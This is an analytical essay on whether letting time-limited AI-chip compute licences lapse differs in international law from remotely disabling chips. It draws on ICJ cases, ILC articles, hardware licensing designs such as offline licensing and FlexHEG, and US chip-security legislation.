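# Letting time-limited compute licences lapse versus actively disabling chips: does the difference matter in international law?

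## The two ways to stop a chip and the legal question they raise

An AI chip is a processor that does very large numbers of simple calculations at once, as training and running an artificial intelligence (AI) model requires. A manufacturer can build such a chip to stop unless someone renews its permission to run, or to keep running until someone sends it a command to stop. Either design could let one state deprive another of computing power, but with the first, the supplying state only has to let the permission expire. The rules of international law that bind all states are mostly prohibitions, and few oblige one state to help another. The choice of design may therefore decide whether a cut-off breaches international law or is an ordinary refusal to supply, like ending a contract.

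### Why a chip might need a licence to run

A country cannot train competitive AI models or run them at scale without enough advanced chips, and there are few places to get them. According to Shivam Kumar's *Rationed Intelligence* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), the software for designing chips is predominantly American, the machines for making them depend on American components, and a single Dutch company, ASML, has a monopoly on the lithography equipment needed for the most advanced chips. The United States relies on this dependence to claim some authority over chips that a foreign factory makes for a foreign buyer. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which proposes a legal ceiling on AI computation, concludes from this concentration that checking compliance would need the cooperation of only a handful of large companies.

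Washington has used this position against China since October 2022. *United States Announces Export Controls* explains that the rules issued that month restrict direct access to the most advanced American chips and cut off indirect access through foreign manufacturers. The rules work through export licences, which are a government's legal permission to ship goods or technology abroad. The policy has changed several times since. According to Kumar, the US Commerce Department sorted every country into three tiers in January 2025, withdrew them in May 2025, and in January 2026 moved from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China.

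An export licence controls the shipment of chips, but once they arrive, the buyer can resell them or thieves can take them. A *time-limited compute licence* would extend control past delivery. It is a signed digital permission that lets a particular chip run for a set time or amount of work, after which the chip stops unless it receives a new licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests such licences for exports to countries where the risk of theft or resale is high. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a version that a firmware update might deliver to existing chips, and notes that regulators could then end a chip's use "simply by not re-issuing new licenses". Manufacturers might also benefit, because a government may be more willing to allow sales to doubtful customers if the chips will not run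 for long without its approval.

The same tool appears in plans for an AI treaty. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes it in a design for a worldwide "Compute Pause Button", which would halt training runs above an agreed size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) mentions operating licences as a hardware feature that verification may require. The *licence authority* is the company, government or treaty body that holds the signing key and decides on renewals.

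The alternative is *remote disablement*, in which someone sends a command or update to stop a chip that would otherwise keep running. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) considers letting regulators disable chips whose operators break the rules. It also warns that malicious actors could seize the mechanism, and that only a very high expected harm from AI may justify building it.

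### A running case

Suppose that companies in one country, the *user state*, have bought 100,000 AI chips and installed them in data centres at home. The chips come from another country, the *supplier state*, where a government agency is the licence authority. A purchase of 100,000 chips is large but plausible. Kumar reports that under the three-tier scheme of January 2025, a middle-tier country could have imported chips equal to about 50,000 NVIDIA H100s over three years before licensing requirements applied, and could have doubled that figure by signing an agreement with the United States.

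In one version of the case, each chip runs on a 30-day compute licence, which the agency renews every month for two years. Then the two governments fall out over a law that the user state is free to pass and plans to. The agency issues no more licences, and all 100,000 chips stop within 30 days as their licences run out. This is a *lapse*. If the agency had instead cancelled the licences on their tenth day, that would have been *early revocation*, which is harder to describe as doing nothing.

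In the other version, the chips run without renewal unless they receive a signed shutdown command. The same agency, in the same dispute, sends the command, and the chips stop.

In both versions, no treaty, contract or other undertaking guarantees the user state that the chips will keep working, and the user state has broken no obligation towards the supplier state. The agency is also a government body in both, so its conduct counts as the supplier state's own, which would be less clear if a private chip company held the key.

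### The legal terms

An *internationally wrongful act* is conduct, "consisting of an action or omission", that is attributable to a state and breaches one of its international obligations. The definition comes from *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles by the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that codifies international law. The obligations themselves come from treaties and custom, not from the articles.

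*Retorsion* is an unfriendly measure that breaches no obligation and so needs no justification. The International Law Commission gives embargoes and the withdrawal of voluntary aid as examples, and considers the motive irrelevant so long as the measure is compatible with the state's obligations to the target.

A *countermeasure* is an act that would otherwise breach an obligation, but that the law excuses, under strict conditions, as a response to an earlier breach by the other state. It may only aim to bring that state back into compliance. In the running case the user state has breached nothing, so the supplier state cannot use this excuse and has to show that stopping the chips was lawful in the first place.

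*Prohibited intervention* is coercive interference in matters that international law leaves a state free to decide, its *reserved domain*. The International Court of Justice gave the rule its modern form in the Nicaragua judgment of 1986. What counts as coercion remains unsettled. *National position of the Netherlands (2019)*, a Dutch government letter to parliament republished by the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre CCDCOE, defines it in essence as compelling a state to do, or refrain from doing, something it would not otherwise choose.

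*Sovereignty* is a state's highest authority within its own borders. The Netherlands holds that it extends to the physical equipment and software there, and that violating another state's sovereignty is a wrongful act in its own right. The United Kingdom does not accept that such a violation is wrongful in itself, as a 2026 Lawfare article notes. Visek (2024), in *International Law and Cyberspace*, reports a US State Department Legal Adviser's view that remote operations on devices in another country are not in themselves unlawful.

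Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the threat or *use of force*, and CCDCOE's *Scenario 17* describes that ban as also binding under customary international law. The Netherlands holds that a cyber operation can amount to force when its scale and effects match those of conventional violence. It adds that very serious economic damage might qualify, although this goes beyond the customary reading.

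### The argument that a lapse is lawful

As of October 2026, no published legal analysis appears to compare letting a licence lapse with disabling a chip remotely. The closest is the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, which examines whether one state's cyber sabotage of another's AI data would amount to force or intervention, but sabotage is clearly an action rather than an omission. The argument for the supplier state therefore has to be built from general rules of international law, and it has four premises.

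1. Letting a compute licence lapse is an omission.
2. An omission is wrongful only where there was a duty to act.
3. Without a special commitment, no state has to keep another state's chips running.
4. Conduct that breaches no such duty is neither intervention nor force, and needs no excuse as a countermeasure.

It follows that a lapse is lawful non-cooperation, in the same class as refusing an export licence.

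The case for premise 1 is that the agency sends no signal and touches no equipment in the user state when the 30 days run out. The chips stop because of a limit they already had when the companies bought them.

Premise 2 needs some care, because an action, like an omission, is wrongful only if it breaches an obligation. The two differ in the kind of obligation that can apply. A state that acts on equipment in another country is subject to broad prohibitions that protect every state without any prior agreement, namely those on force, on intervention and, for governments that accept it as a separate rule, on violating sovereignty. On this argument, a state that merely fails to act breaches international law only if some rule required it to act. The off-command in the running case acts on 100,000 machines on foreign soil, so it must comply with all of those prohibitions. The lapse would be unlawful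 only if there were a *duty to renew*, meaning an international obligation, from whatever source, to keep issuing compute licences.

State practice gives premise 3 considerable support. The Czech Republic's *Position paper on the application of international law in cyberspace* classes import and export restrictions as retorsion unless the state has a specific obligation not to impose them. The Dutch position is closer to the chip case because it treats cutting off another state's access to servers and other digital infrastructure as retorsion, provided that no treaty guarantees the access. But the Dutch example concerns infrastructure on the territory of the state that cuts off access, whereas the 100,000 chips are in the user state and belong to companies there. To rely on the example, the supplier state has to argue that it is withholding the next licence, which it has not yet issued and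 which nobody else owns.

For premise 4, the supplier state can point to the breadth of retorsion. It can argue that if a government may impose an embargo whatever its motive, wanting the user state to drop a law cannot make the embargo unlawful, and that refusing a new licence is an embargo on a digital good. As for force, the Dutch position quotes an official advisory report according to which suspending trade relations has not so far counted as force under the Charter, however disadvantageous it is to the other state.

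If this argument succeeds, the supplier state does not need an earlier wrong by the user state to justify the lapse, and the user state can respond only with unfriendly but lawful acts. If it fails, the lapse is a wrongful act, and the user state may demand that it cease, claim reparation and take countermeasures. The user state would have to be confident of its legal position before taking countermeasures, because the International Law Commission warns that a state does so at its own risk and may itself be responsible for a wrongful act if there was no prior breach.

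### The case for treating both designs alike

Those who reject the argument can point to what happens in the user state's data centres. In both versions of the running case, the same 100,000 chips stop working, for the same reason, on the decision of the same agency. The agency also had the same control over the chips throughout, since it could have stopped them in any month for two years. In *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, the commentator Kellerman objects to remote chip controls, calling them an enormous transfer of power to one country, the United States. A power to withhold renewal would transfer much the same control.

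Writers on the technology often do not separate the two designs either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists expiring licences under hardware kill switches and describes remote disablement as a variant of the off-switch. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) likens periodic authorisation to remotely deactivating a lost iPhone, although the phone stops on command, whereas a chip without authorisation stops by default. Petrie himself describes his mechanism as disabling chips unless they have an unused licence.

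Governments may not care about the distinction either. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) defines a kill switch as disabling or degrading a system by cutting off the access or updates it needs, which clearly covers a lapse. Its recent example is the US order of June 2026 that made the AI company Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models. The company could comply only by switching the models off for everyone, and the US government later reversed the order. Allied governments responded by discussing a channel that would restore access for trusted partners. That is evidence that states take such a cut-off seriously, but a state can want guaranteed access without believing that its supplier broke the law.

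The legal case for treating lapse and disabling alike has more support in the texts. On force, the Dutch position is that whether the prohibition applies depends on an operation's effects, not on how it achieves them. On coercion, White (2025), in *The Silent Treatment*, describes a form that requires no demand or threat, only conduct that in itself deprives a state of the ability to control its own affairs. Both statements concern operations, and White's definition refers to an action by the intervening state, so a supplier state that let a licence lapse can reply that it took no action.

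But the supplier state did act. It required the expiry mechanism, approved the sale of chips that contained it, let the user state build services on them for two years, and then withheld the licences. The International Law Commission accepts that a wrongful act may consist of several actions and omissions together, so a court need not consider the withholding alone. If courts did consider it alone, any government that wanted an off-switch could avoid legal risk by having engineers make it work through expiry.

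This objection is to premise 1, but an opponent can also accept the first three premises and still deny the conclusion. Premise 3 is only that no rule obliges the supplier state to renew. The ban on coercive intervention is a separate obligation, and a state might breach it by withholding something it was otherwise free to withhold. Similarly, a blackmailer may be free to publish a secret and still commit a crime by demanding money for silence. The International Law Commission disregards the motive for an embargo only where the embargo is compatible with the state's other obligations. Anyone who calls the lapse retorsion is therefore assuming that it is not prohibited intervention, which is the point in dispute.

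## How expiring licences and remote disablement work

A lawyer deciding whether the supplier state interfered with the 100,000 chips or merely stopped providing something they needed has to know what the agency sends, what the chip does by itself, and what happens if nobody acts. Engineers have worked out the expiring licence in some detail. They have written much less about the off-command, and some of the leading designers doubt that such a command would reach a chip whose owner wanted to keep it running.

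### A licence that runs out

The simplest version is Petrie's 2024 design, which he calls *offline licensing*. It works through the chip's firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls it. The chip needs no live connection to the regulator while it runs.

The licence is a small file containing the number of clock cycles the chip may run, the identity number of the one chip that may use the licence, and the licence's own serial number. A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that times a chip's work. Petrie counts cycles because every AI chip can already track them and because they approximate running time, which is easy to write rules about. The regulator signs the file with a private key, a secret number that only the regulator should hold. The firmware contains the matching public key, which lets the chip check signatures but not produce them.

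From there the chip goes through four steps.

1. At start-up, once the chip has confirmed that its firmware is genuine, it looks in its own memory for an unused licence. The identity number has to match the chip, the serial number has to be higher than that of any licence the chip has used before, the allowance has to be a sensible figure, and the signature has to fit the regulator's public key.
2. If no licence passes these checks, the chip sends an error message requesting more and computes nothing until it gets one.
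3. If a licence passes, the chip records the serial number so that the same licence will not work twice, adds the allowance to a meter, and runs normally.
4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero the chip halts and goes back to step 1.

The regulator's only role is to sign the licence file in advance. Everything after that happens on the chip, in the user state, under firmware that the manufacturer wrote and the buyer received. When the meter reaches zero, the only message sent is the chip's request for another licence.

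Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 clock cycles. A chip working continuously would use them up in about 6.8 days at 1.7 GHz (1.7 billion cycles a second), or about 5.8 days at 2 GHz. At those speeds, each 30-day licence in the running case would have to allow about 4.4 to 5.2 × 10^15 cycles.

This kind of meter measures use rather than calendar time, so when a chip stops depends partly on how much its owner uses it. In Petrie's minimal design, a chip also loses the rest of its current licence when it is switched off. If the agency stopped issuing licences, the 100,000 chips would therefore stop working one by one over days or weeks, some of them early because of a power cut or a repair.

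Each licence works on only one chip, so running 100,000 chips all year would take about 5.4 to 6.3 million licences of the sample size, or about 1.2 million 30-day licences. That is too many for officials to consider one at a time. Petrie expects that owners and regulators could automate most of the reporting and licence entry, and he suggests that manufacturers could distribute licences from their existing servers while the regulator still decides whether to issue them.

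If licences renew automatically, however, someone at the agency has to take the user state's chips off the renewal list to make them lapse. That person works entirely on the supplier state's own computers and sends nothing abroad, but without that step the licences would have kept coming. If officials instead approve each monthly batch by hand, they can let the licences lapse by not approving the next batch.

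There may also be a delay between the decision and its effect. Petrie would ideally let a chip store several licences, so that work does not stop because a licence file is missing. An owner with three months of stored licences could then continue for three months after the decision. To limit this delay, the regulator could issue new licences only to chips that prove they have used the old ones.

The design could be added to chips that companies have already bought. Petrie estimates that a proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version about six, and says that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, appears to have the necessary security features. Governments might compel owners to install the new firmware, or make installation a condition of easier export approval or of the warranty. Chips that used to run without limit would then need permission to run. Adding the limit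 to a chip that someone already owns differs from letting a licence expire on a chip that had the limit when its owner bought it.

All of this works only if the owner cannot alter the firmware, the meter or the record of used licences. Petrie accepts that a firmware-only version is not fully secure. The legal question arises only if the mechanism resists tampering, so the running case assumes that it does.

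### Chips that have to request permission

Some chips may lack secure memory to record used licences. For these, Petrie describes a variant in which the chip generates a request at start-up, including random data so that no two requests are alike. The owner forwards the request to the regulator, who signs and returns it, and the chip then runs for a set number of operations before it has to make another request. The regulator's system could immediately sign requests from owners with prior approval.

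The variant changes how the supplier stops licensing, because every new period starts with a specific request that the agency grants, refuses or leaves unanswered. The user state can show when it made the request and what reply, if any, it received. Under the basic design, the agency can send out licences that nobody has requested, and when it stops, the only record may be the absence of a new batch. The variant also prevents the user state's companies from keeping signed licences in reserve, since each licence answers a single request.

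Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) make a more ambitious proposal in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, usually shortened to FlexHEG. They would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller processor, through which all data and instructions to and from the chip would pass. This *guarantee processor* could confirm to outsiders how the owner is using the chip and enforce rules.

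One possible rule is an *operating licence*, a cryptographic permission from some authority to perform particular actions. One government or a group of governments could sign it. The authority could require a licence only for very large training runs, or for any use at all. Petrie and colleagues would put a time limit on the licence so that the authority can revoke it by declining to issue another. They acknowledge that requiring a licence for general use is in effect a remote off-switch.

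They also argue that an expiring licence is the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch. An owner ultimately controls what information reaches a chip in the owner's own building, so a "stop" signal may never get through. With an expiring licence, blocking outside messages also blocks renewal, so the chip still stops working. A supplier state may therefore have an engineering reason to choose expiry, separate from its legal position, which would make it harder to argue that it chose the design only for legal advantage.

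The FlexHEG proposal describes two other ways a chip could stop when nobody acts. First, the guarantee processor could block the chip unless the owner installs a firmware update at regular intervals, such as every three months, and whoever controls the interval could shorten or lengthen it. A supplier that published no more updates would presumably stop the chips as surely as one that issued no more licences. Second, the processor could require the chip to confirm its location by exchanging signals with a trusted server. Petrie and colleagues point out that the server's operator could shut down a particular chip by not replying to it.

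A chip may still do some work after its licence expires. The proposal's *baseline ruleset* would allow certain uses, such as small-scale computing or running a model that the authorities have approved as safe. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes an earlier scheme from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that would reduce an unlicensed chip to 1% of its performance. The running case uses the harshest version, in which the chips stop completely.

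### Commands, updates and embedded off-switches

With a plain off-command, by contrast, the agency must act to stop a chip. It signs a message and sends it to the data centre, where code on the chip checks the signature and shuts the chip down. If the agency never sends the message, or the message gets lost, the chip keeps running.

A disabling update has the same default, but it works by replacing the chip's firmware with a version that removes or reduces the chip's functions. Chips with standard protections accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, so an agency that holds only the licensing key needs the manufacturer to write and sign the update. It may also need the owner's staff to install it. The two methods can be combined, because in the FlexHEG proposal a chip stops working if its owner ignores an update. The supplier can publish an update with a new restriction, and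 the owner must either install it or lose the use of the chip.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes the third design, which would build thousands of small circuits into every AI chip, each controlling a function the chip cannot do without. Each circuit keeps its own allowance, which starts at zero when the power comes on, rises when a valid licence arrives, and falls with every operation. If the allowance runs out, the circuit blocks its part of the chip. The name "off-switch" is misleading because the chip stops without anyone sending a command to turn it off. Petrie compares the design to a dead man's switch, which stops a train when the driver lets go of the handle.

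So the embedded "off-switch" has no off signal. Petrie gives much the same reason as the FlexHEG proposal, which is that a signal could not reliably reach a chip that is in an unknown place, behind shielding or offline. Ten thousand of the extra circuits would take up about 0.5% of the area of a chip like the H100. Each circuit generates a random number and needs its own licence made for that number. One of Petrie's calculations assumes 1,000 circuits per chip and two licences per circuit per day, so the 100,000 chips in the running case would need 200 million signed licences daily.

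Chips that need a current licence to keep running can also stop by accident. Petrie considers what would happen if the network between the chips and the licence authority failed, or if someone destroyed every copy of the signing keys, which would disable the chips permanently. His precautions include keeping backup keys in several places, delivering licences by satellite or on a storage device, and making licences last for days so that there is time to repair a connection. When a licence doesn't arrive, the data centre's operators may not know at first whether the cause is a broken connection or a political decision. If the chips stopped after an off-command, the user state would have less doubt, because somebody must have used the key to issue it.

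If nobody acts, a chip stops under offline licensing, the request variant, a FlexHEG licence for general use and the embedded off-switch. It keeps running where the supplier relies on an off-command or a disabling update. The usual labels do not match this distinction. The main example of remote disablement in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* is an authority withholding a chip's next licence, which is a lapse.

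### Five cases

The distinction between stopping by default and stopping on command omits some facts that could matter in law, such as whether the user requested a renewal and whether the buyer knew about the limit. The table separates five cases. They assume the agency and 30-day licences of the running case, except that the chips in the off-command case need no licence and those in the last case have a hidden timer instead of a licence.

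| Case | Who acts, and when | Where the code runs | If the user does nothing | If the supplier does nothing | Is it reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent expiry | Nobody at the moment of the halt; the agency signed the last licence up to 30 days earlier | On the chip | The chip stops, unless the agency sends a licence unasked | The chip stops when the licence runs out | Yes, with a new licence |
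| Refusal of a renewal request | The agency, when it answers the request | The agency's computers handle the request; the halt happens on the chip | There is no request to refuse, and the case becomes silent expiry | The request goes unanswered, and the chip stops when the licence runs out | Yes, with a new licence |
| Early revocation | The agency, before the licence ends, for example on day 10 | On the chip, which has to receive the cancellation | The chip stops on day 10 | The chip runs until day 30 | Usually, with a new licence |
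| Off-command | The agency, at any time it chooses | On the chip, which has to receive the command | The chip stops on command | The chip keeps running | Depends on the command: a pause is reversible, physical damage is not |
| Undisclosed timer | Whoever installed the timer, before delivery or in a later update | On the chip | The chip stops at the set time | The chip stops at the set time | Only if the supplier removes or resets the timer |

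Offline licensing alone does not allow early revocation. In Petrie's four steps, a chip that has accepted a licence does not check with the regulator again until the allowance runs out, so the regulator cannot cancel a 30-day licence on day 10. To do so, it would need a chip that accepts cancellation messages, which would effectively be off-commands. Alternatively, it could promise 30 days of use, issue the licences one day at a time, and withhold the eleventh. The chips would then stop by default when the tenth licence expired, even though the regulator had cut short the promised period. The user state will have planned around that period rather than the length of each licence.

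Whether a shutdown can be reversed also depends on design details that the terms "expiry" and "disablement" leave out. A command that only pauses a chip does no more lasting damage than an expired licence. The FlexHEG proposal includes an option to destroy a chip permanently by burning out microscopic fuses, but only when sensors detect tampering with the enclosure. That system is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. If chips stop in the middle of a training run, the data centre also loses work that a new licence does not restore by itself.

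An undisclosed timer, a device familiar from older software, works almost identically to silent expiry: code already on the chip counts down, and the chip stops without anyone sending anything. But the buyer never knew of the limit, so they could not have requested a renewal and had no reason to prepare for the halt. A rule that looked only at what the supplier did on the last day would treat the two cases alike, which makes the undisclosed timer a difficult case for the view that the supplier's inactivity settles the matter.

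### What exists at the end of 2026

No supplier state is known to have a system like the one in the running case. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) grades 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. From highest to lowest, the grades are deployable now, near-term (needs engineering work but no fundamental research), requiring research and development (plausible but with no working prototype), and speculative.

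On this scale, embedded off-switches and hardware-enforced licensing both require research and development. Remote disablement has the same technical rating but is rated politically speculative, because many states would not accept one government holding such a power. Estimating a chip's location from how long it takes to reply to known servers is rated near-term. The paper cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip metering, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have it.

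Petrie's 2024 estimate of a year for a firmware version looks optimistic beside these figures, but it was for a minimal version that uses security features already on the chip. The 2026 paper also rates licensing built on existing commercial features as near-term. Its lower grade is for a system that would withstand a hostile state with the chips in its possession. A supplier state that wanted to control chips in another country would probably need something closer to that standard.

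Customers can already buy licences that activate certain functions of a processor. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* gives the example of Intel On Demand. Intel On Demand shows that buyers will accept hardware whose functions depend on a signed permission, but it is weaker evidence that they would accept hardware that stops working altogether when a foreign government declines to renew the licence.

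Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, has publicly rejected the idea of a kill switch. In August 2025, after Chinese regulators summoned the company, it denied that its chips contained any. The denial clearly covers a command to switch a chip off, and it would also cover an expiring licence under Chavez's broader definition of a kill switch.

Nvidia's position on tracking has changed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements then before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review interview, reports that Nvidia representatives had privately told Representative Bill Foster that tracking was feasible. Foster acknowledged that they had put nothing in writing,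 and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require its "neocloud" customers outside the United States (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the software can track where processors are for US government audits. Tracking does not stop a chip from working, but a licence authority could use it to decide which chips to leave off the next renewal list.

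The tracking requirements come from the Chip Security Act, a US bill against chip smuggling. The version that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have required every covered chip to have location verification before export, starting within 180 days. It would also have ordered a study of further measures, including "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, and allowed the Commerce Department to require such measures later. That came close to authorising remote disablement, at least of smuggled chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objected that a security mechanism on the chip could let attackers disable the chip entirely.

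Representative Bill Huizenga offered a later version of the text for the annual defence bill in June 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) drops the study of ways to modify a chip's functions. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a mechanism that can reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. The mechanism could rely on location checks through a trusted server, periodic audits at the buyer's site, or attestations by a reliable company, so even location tracking by the chip itself is not strictly compulsory.

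The June text also provides that nothing in it directs the department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing restricts where a chip will work). This is narrower than a ban, because it concerns only what the section directs the department to do and leaves the department's other enforcement powers under export law unchanged. Within two years the department would also have to start considering enhancements, including ways to prevent unauthorised use, and it could make them compulsory for later exports. A future administration that wanted expiring licences would probably look for authority in that provision or in the older export statute, and could expect a dispute over whether Congress had meant to allow such licences.

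The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate's version of the defence bill included it. On 3 December, according to Eastland, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to put it into the final version. Eastland's sources described the changes as minimal. The final text was not yet public, and both chambers still had to pass the package. Eastland describes the requirement as a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism, which matches the June text. Under that text, if a check fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, the department may require a report to its export control bureau, but the chip keeps working.

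## Whether letting a licence lapse counts as an omission

The supplier state starts by arguing that letting a compute licence lapse is an omission, and that an omission is wrongful only where there was a duty to act. The claim about duty is easier to test, because international judges have held states responsible for doing nothing and have explained why. It is less certain that a lapse is an omission, because the supplier state required the timer and decides every month whether to renew the licence.

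### When doing nothing is wrongful

According to the commentary on Article 2 in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), actions and omissions do not differ in principle, and cases about omissions are at least as numerous as those about actions. The Commission also warns that an omission can be hard to isolate from its circumstances. Calling the lapse an omission therefore does not excuse it, but failing to act breaches an obligation only if that obligation required action.

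That obligation need not come from a treaty. On 22 October 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, in a channel that the Royal Navy had swept in 1944 and checked in early 1945. The International Court of Justice could not establish who had laid the mines, but it found in *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949) that nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge. The nearest mine was about 500 metres from the shore, and laying the field would have taken two hours or more. When the court's experts sent a blacked-out motor ship past a lookout post on a moonless night, observers on shore saw and heard it.

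Albania therefore had to notify shipping of the minefield and warn the ships approaching it. A lookout reported the British ships almost two hours before the first explosion, yet nobody warned them. The court called these failures "grave omissions" and held Albania responsible for the explosions and the resulting deaths. It based the duty to warn on elementary considerations of humanity, the freedom of maritime communication, and every state's obligation not to knowingly let its territory be used against the rights of other states.

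Under *Corfu Channel*, a state that supplies chips cannot show that it had no duty merely by showing that it signed no treaty. It also cannot escape responsibility by arguing that the timer, and not the agency, caused the shutdown, because Albania was responsible for explosions that it had only failed to prevent. But the case would more readily support a duty to warn of a dangerous shutdown than a duty to renew licences, because the judges required Albania to tell ships about the mines but not to provide them with anything else.

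In the Tehran hostages case, the duty did come from treaties. On 4 November 1979 militants overran the US embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage, and for about three hours no Iranian official intervened. The International Court of Justice (1980) did not attribute the attack to Iran, because the evidence did not show that any state body had ordered it. The court still held Iran responsible for its inaction, which it considered a clear and serious violation of the Vienna Conventions on diplomatic and consular relations.

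The court found that the Iranian authorities knew their obligations, knew from the embassy's appeals that they had to act urgently, had the means to act, and completely failed to do so. As evidence that they had the means, it pointed to February 1979, when Revolutionary Guards had quickly freed the ambassador and his staff after an earlier attack.

The agency in the running case resembles the Iranian authorities in most of these respects. It knows that 100,000 chips will stop and could keep them running by signing some files, but it does not sign them. Unlike the Iranian authorities, it has no obligation comparable to the duty to protect an embassy. Premise 2 therefore holds, but it does not protect the supplier state if the user state can identify a duty to renew.

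### The timer as a time bomb

Someone who plants a time bomb causes the explosion by acting, even if they are asleep when it goes off. Letting a licence lapse can look similar. On this view, the supplier state acted when it required the expiry mechanism, and the lapse completes that act.

The supplier state can reply that it told the buyers about the timer. A bomb destroys something that its victims had independently of the bomber, whereas the user state's companies bought chips that they knew would run for 30 days at a time. They received the full 30 days under every licence, so they lost nothing that the supplier had given them when the last one expired. They had no claim to another licence unless someone had promised one.

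This answers the objection for a disclosed timer on a new chip, but not for every timer. If the supplier hid the timer, the buyers reasonably believed their chips had no time limit, and the comparison with a bomb is fair. The reply is also weak where a firmware update adds licensing to chips that companies already own, as Petrie proposes. A lapse would then take away something the owners had before the supplier intervened, even if the supplier sent nothing on the last day.

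Disclosure is also limited because the buyers are companies, and a company that accepts a 30-day licence does not waive its government's right to be free from foreign intervention. Disclosure can still establish how much the supplier sold.

Another case is a bomber who has time to defuse the bomb but leaves it ticking. Philosophers disagree about whether this later failure counts as doing harm or only allowing it. *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh, 2025) summarises an argument by Hanna that there may be no stable middle position. On this argument, the reasons for thinking the failure worse than merely allowing harm seem to make it equivalent to doing harm, and the reasons for thinking it less bad than doing harm seem to make it equivalent to merely allowing it. The supplier state is in a similar position every month, since the agency started the countdown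 and could still extend it. The state's inaction on day 30 is therefore a weaker defence than the buyers' knowledge of the limit.

### A refusal is a decision

If the companies apply for renewal and the agency refuses, the refusal is a decision with a date and perhaps stated reasons. The user state can argue that this decision is an act, whatever the chips do afterwards.

The Tehran judgment gives this argument some support. On 17 November 1979 Ayatollah Khomeini, Iran's leader, decreed that the hostages would stay where they were until the United States handed over the former Shah for trial and returned his property. The International Court of Justice held that this decision turned the continuing occupation into an act of the Iranian state. It regarded the resulting breaches as even more serious than the earlier failure to protect the embassy.

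But the decree had this effect because militants were already occupying the embassy and holding its staff. By approving the occupation, Iran adopted it and made the militants its agents. Refusing to renew a licence does not turn anyone else's conduct into the supplier state's own. After the refusal, the agency still sends nothing to the data centres, and the chips stop as they would have if it had never opened the application. Refusing an export licence is also a decision, but that does not make it interference with the foreign buyer's factory. The decision matters mainly as evidence that the agency knew what would happen and wanted it. That evidence would help the user state if that state could show a duty to renew, and it may matter in deciding whether the refusal was coercive.

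The objection is harder to answer when licences renew automatically, because an official then has to stop the renewal by taking the user state's chips off the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* discusses a similar example, in which a benefactor phones an attorney to cancel a regular payment that would have kept a starving child alive. The phone call is an action, yet arguably the benefactor only allows the child to die. Inaction may also count as doing harm, as when an actor spoils a performance by not turning up. Philosophers dispute both examples, but if these descriptions are right, the distinction between action and inaction is not the same as the one between doing and allowing harm.

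On that reading, editing the renewal list could still count as withholding licences, because the companies lose only licences not yet issued.

### Control over the outcome

The agency's control over the chips shows only that it could have kept them running. A user state might object that the agency can stop the chips with certainty under either design, so it should not matter whether officials press a button or wait for the licence to expire at the end of the month. But in *Corfu Channel*, the International Court of Justice refused to infer responsibility from Albania's exclusive control over its waters, or even to infer from that control alone that Albania knew of the mines.

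The court did accept that exclusive control can make direct proof difficult, and it allowed Britain to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. A user state could ask for similar treatment. If its chips stopped after a quarrel and the agency blamed a broken server, the records that could settle the matter would be in the supplier state. Relying on circumstantial evidence would help the user state prove that the lapse was deliberate, but it would still have to show that a deliberate lapse was unlawful.

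Allowing an outcome does not become doing just because the outcome is certain, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the only person able to water a plant can guarantee its death by not watering it.

Under a test proposed by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, a person *does* harm if the harm would not have happened had they temporarily lost the ability to act. If everyone at the agency fell unconscious for a month, chips that needed hand-approved licences would stop, and chips that waited for an off-command would keep running. With automatic renewals, the server would go on issuing licences, so taking chips off the automatic list is closer to sending an off-command. Bennett's test and the example of the cancelled payment therefore lead to opposite conclusions. A supplier state that wants to rely on its inactivity would be safer approving each batch by hand.

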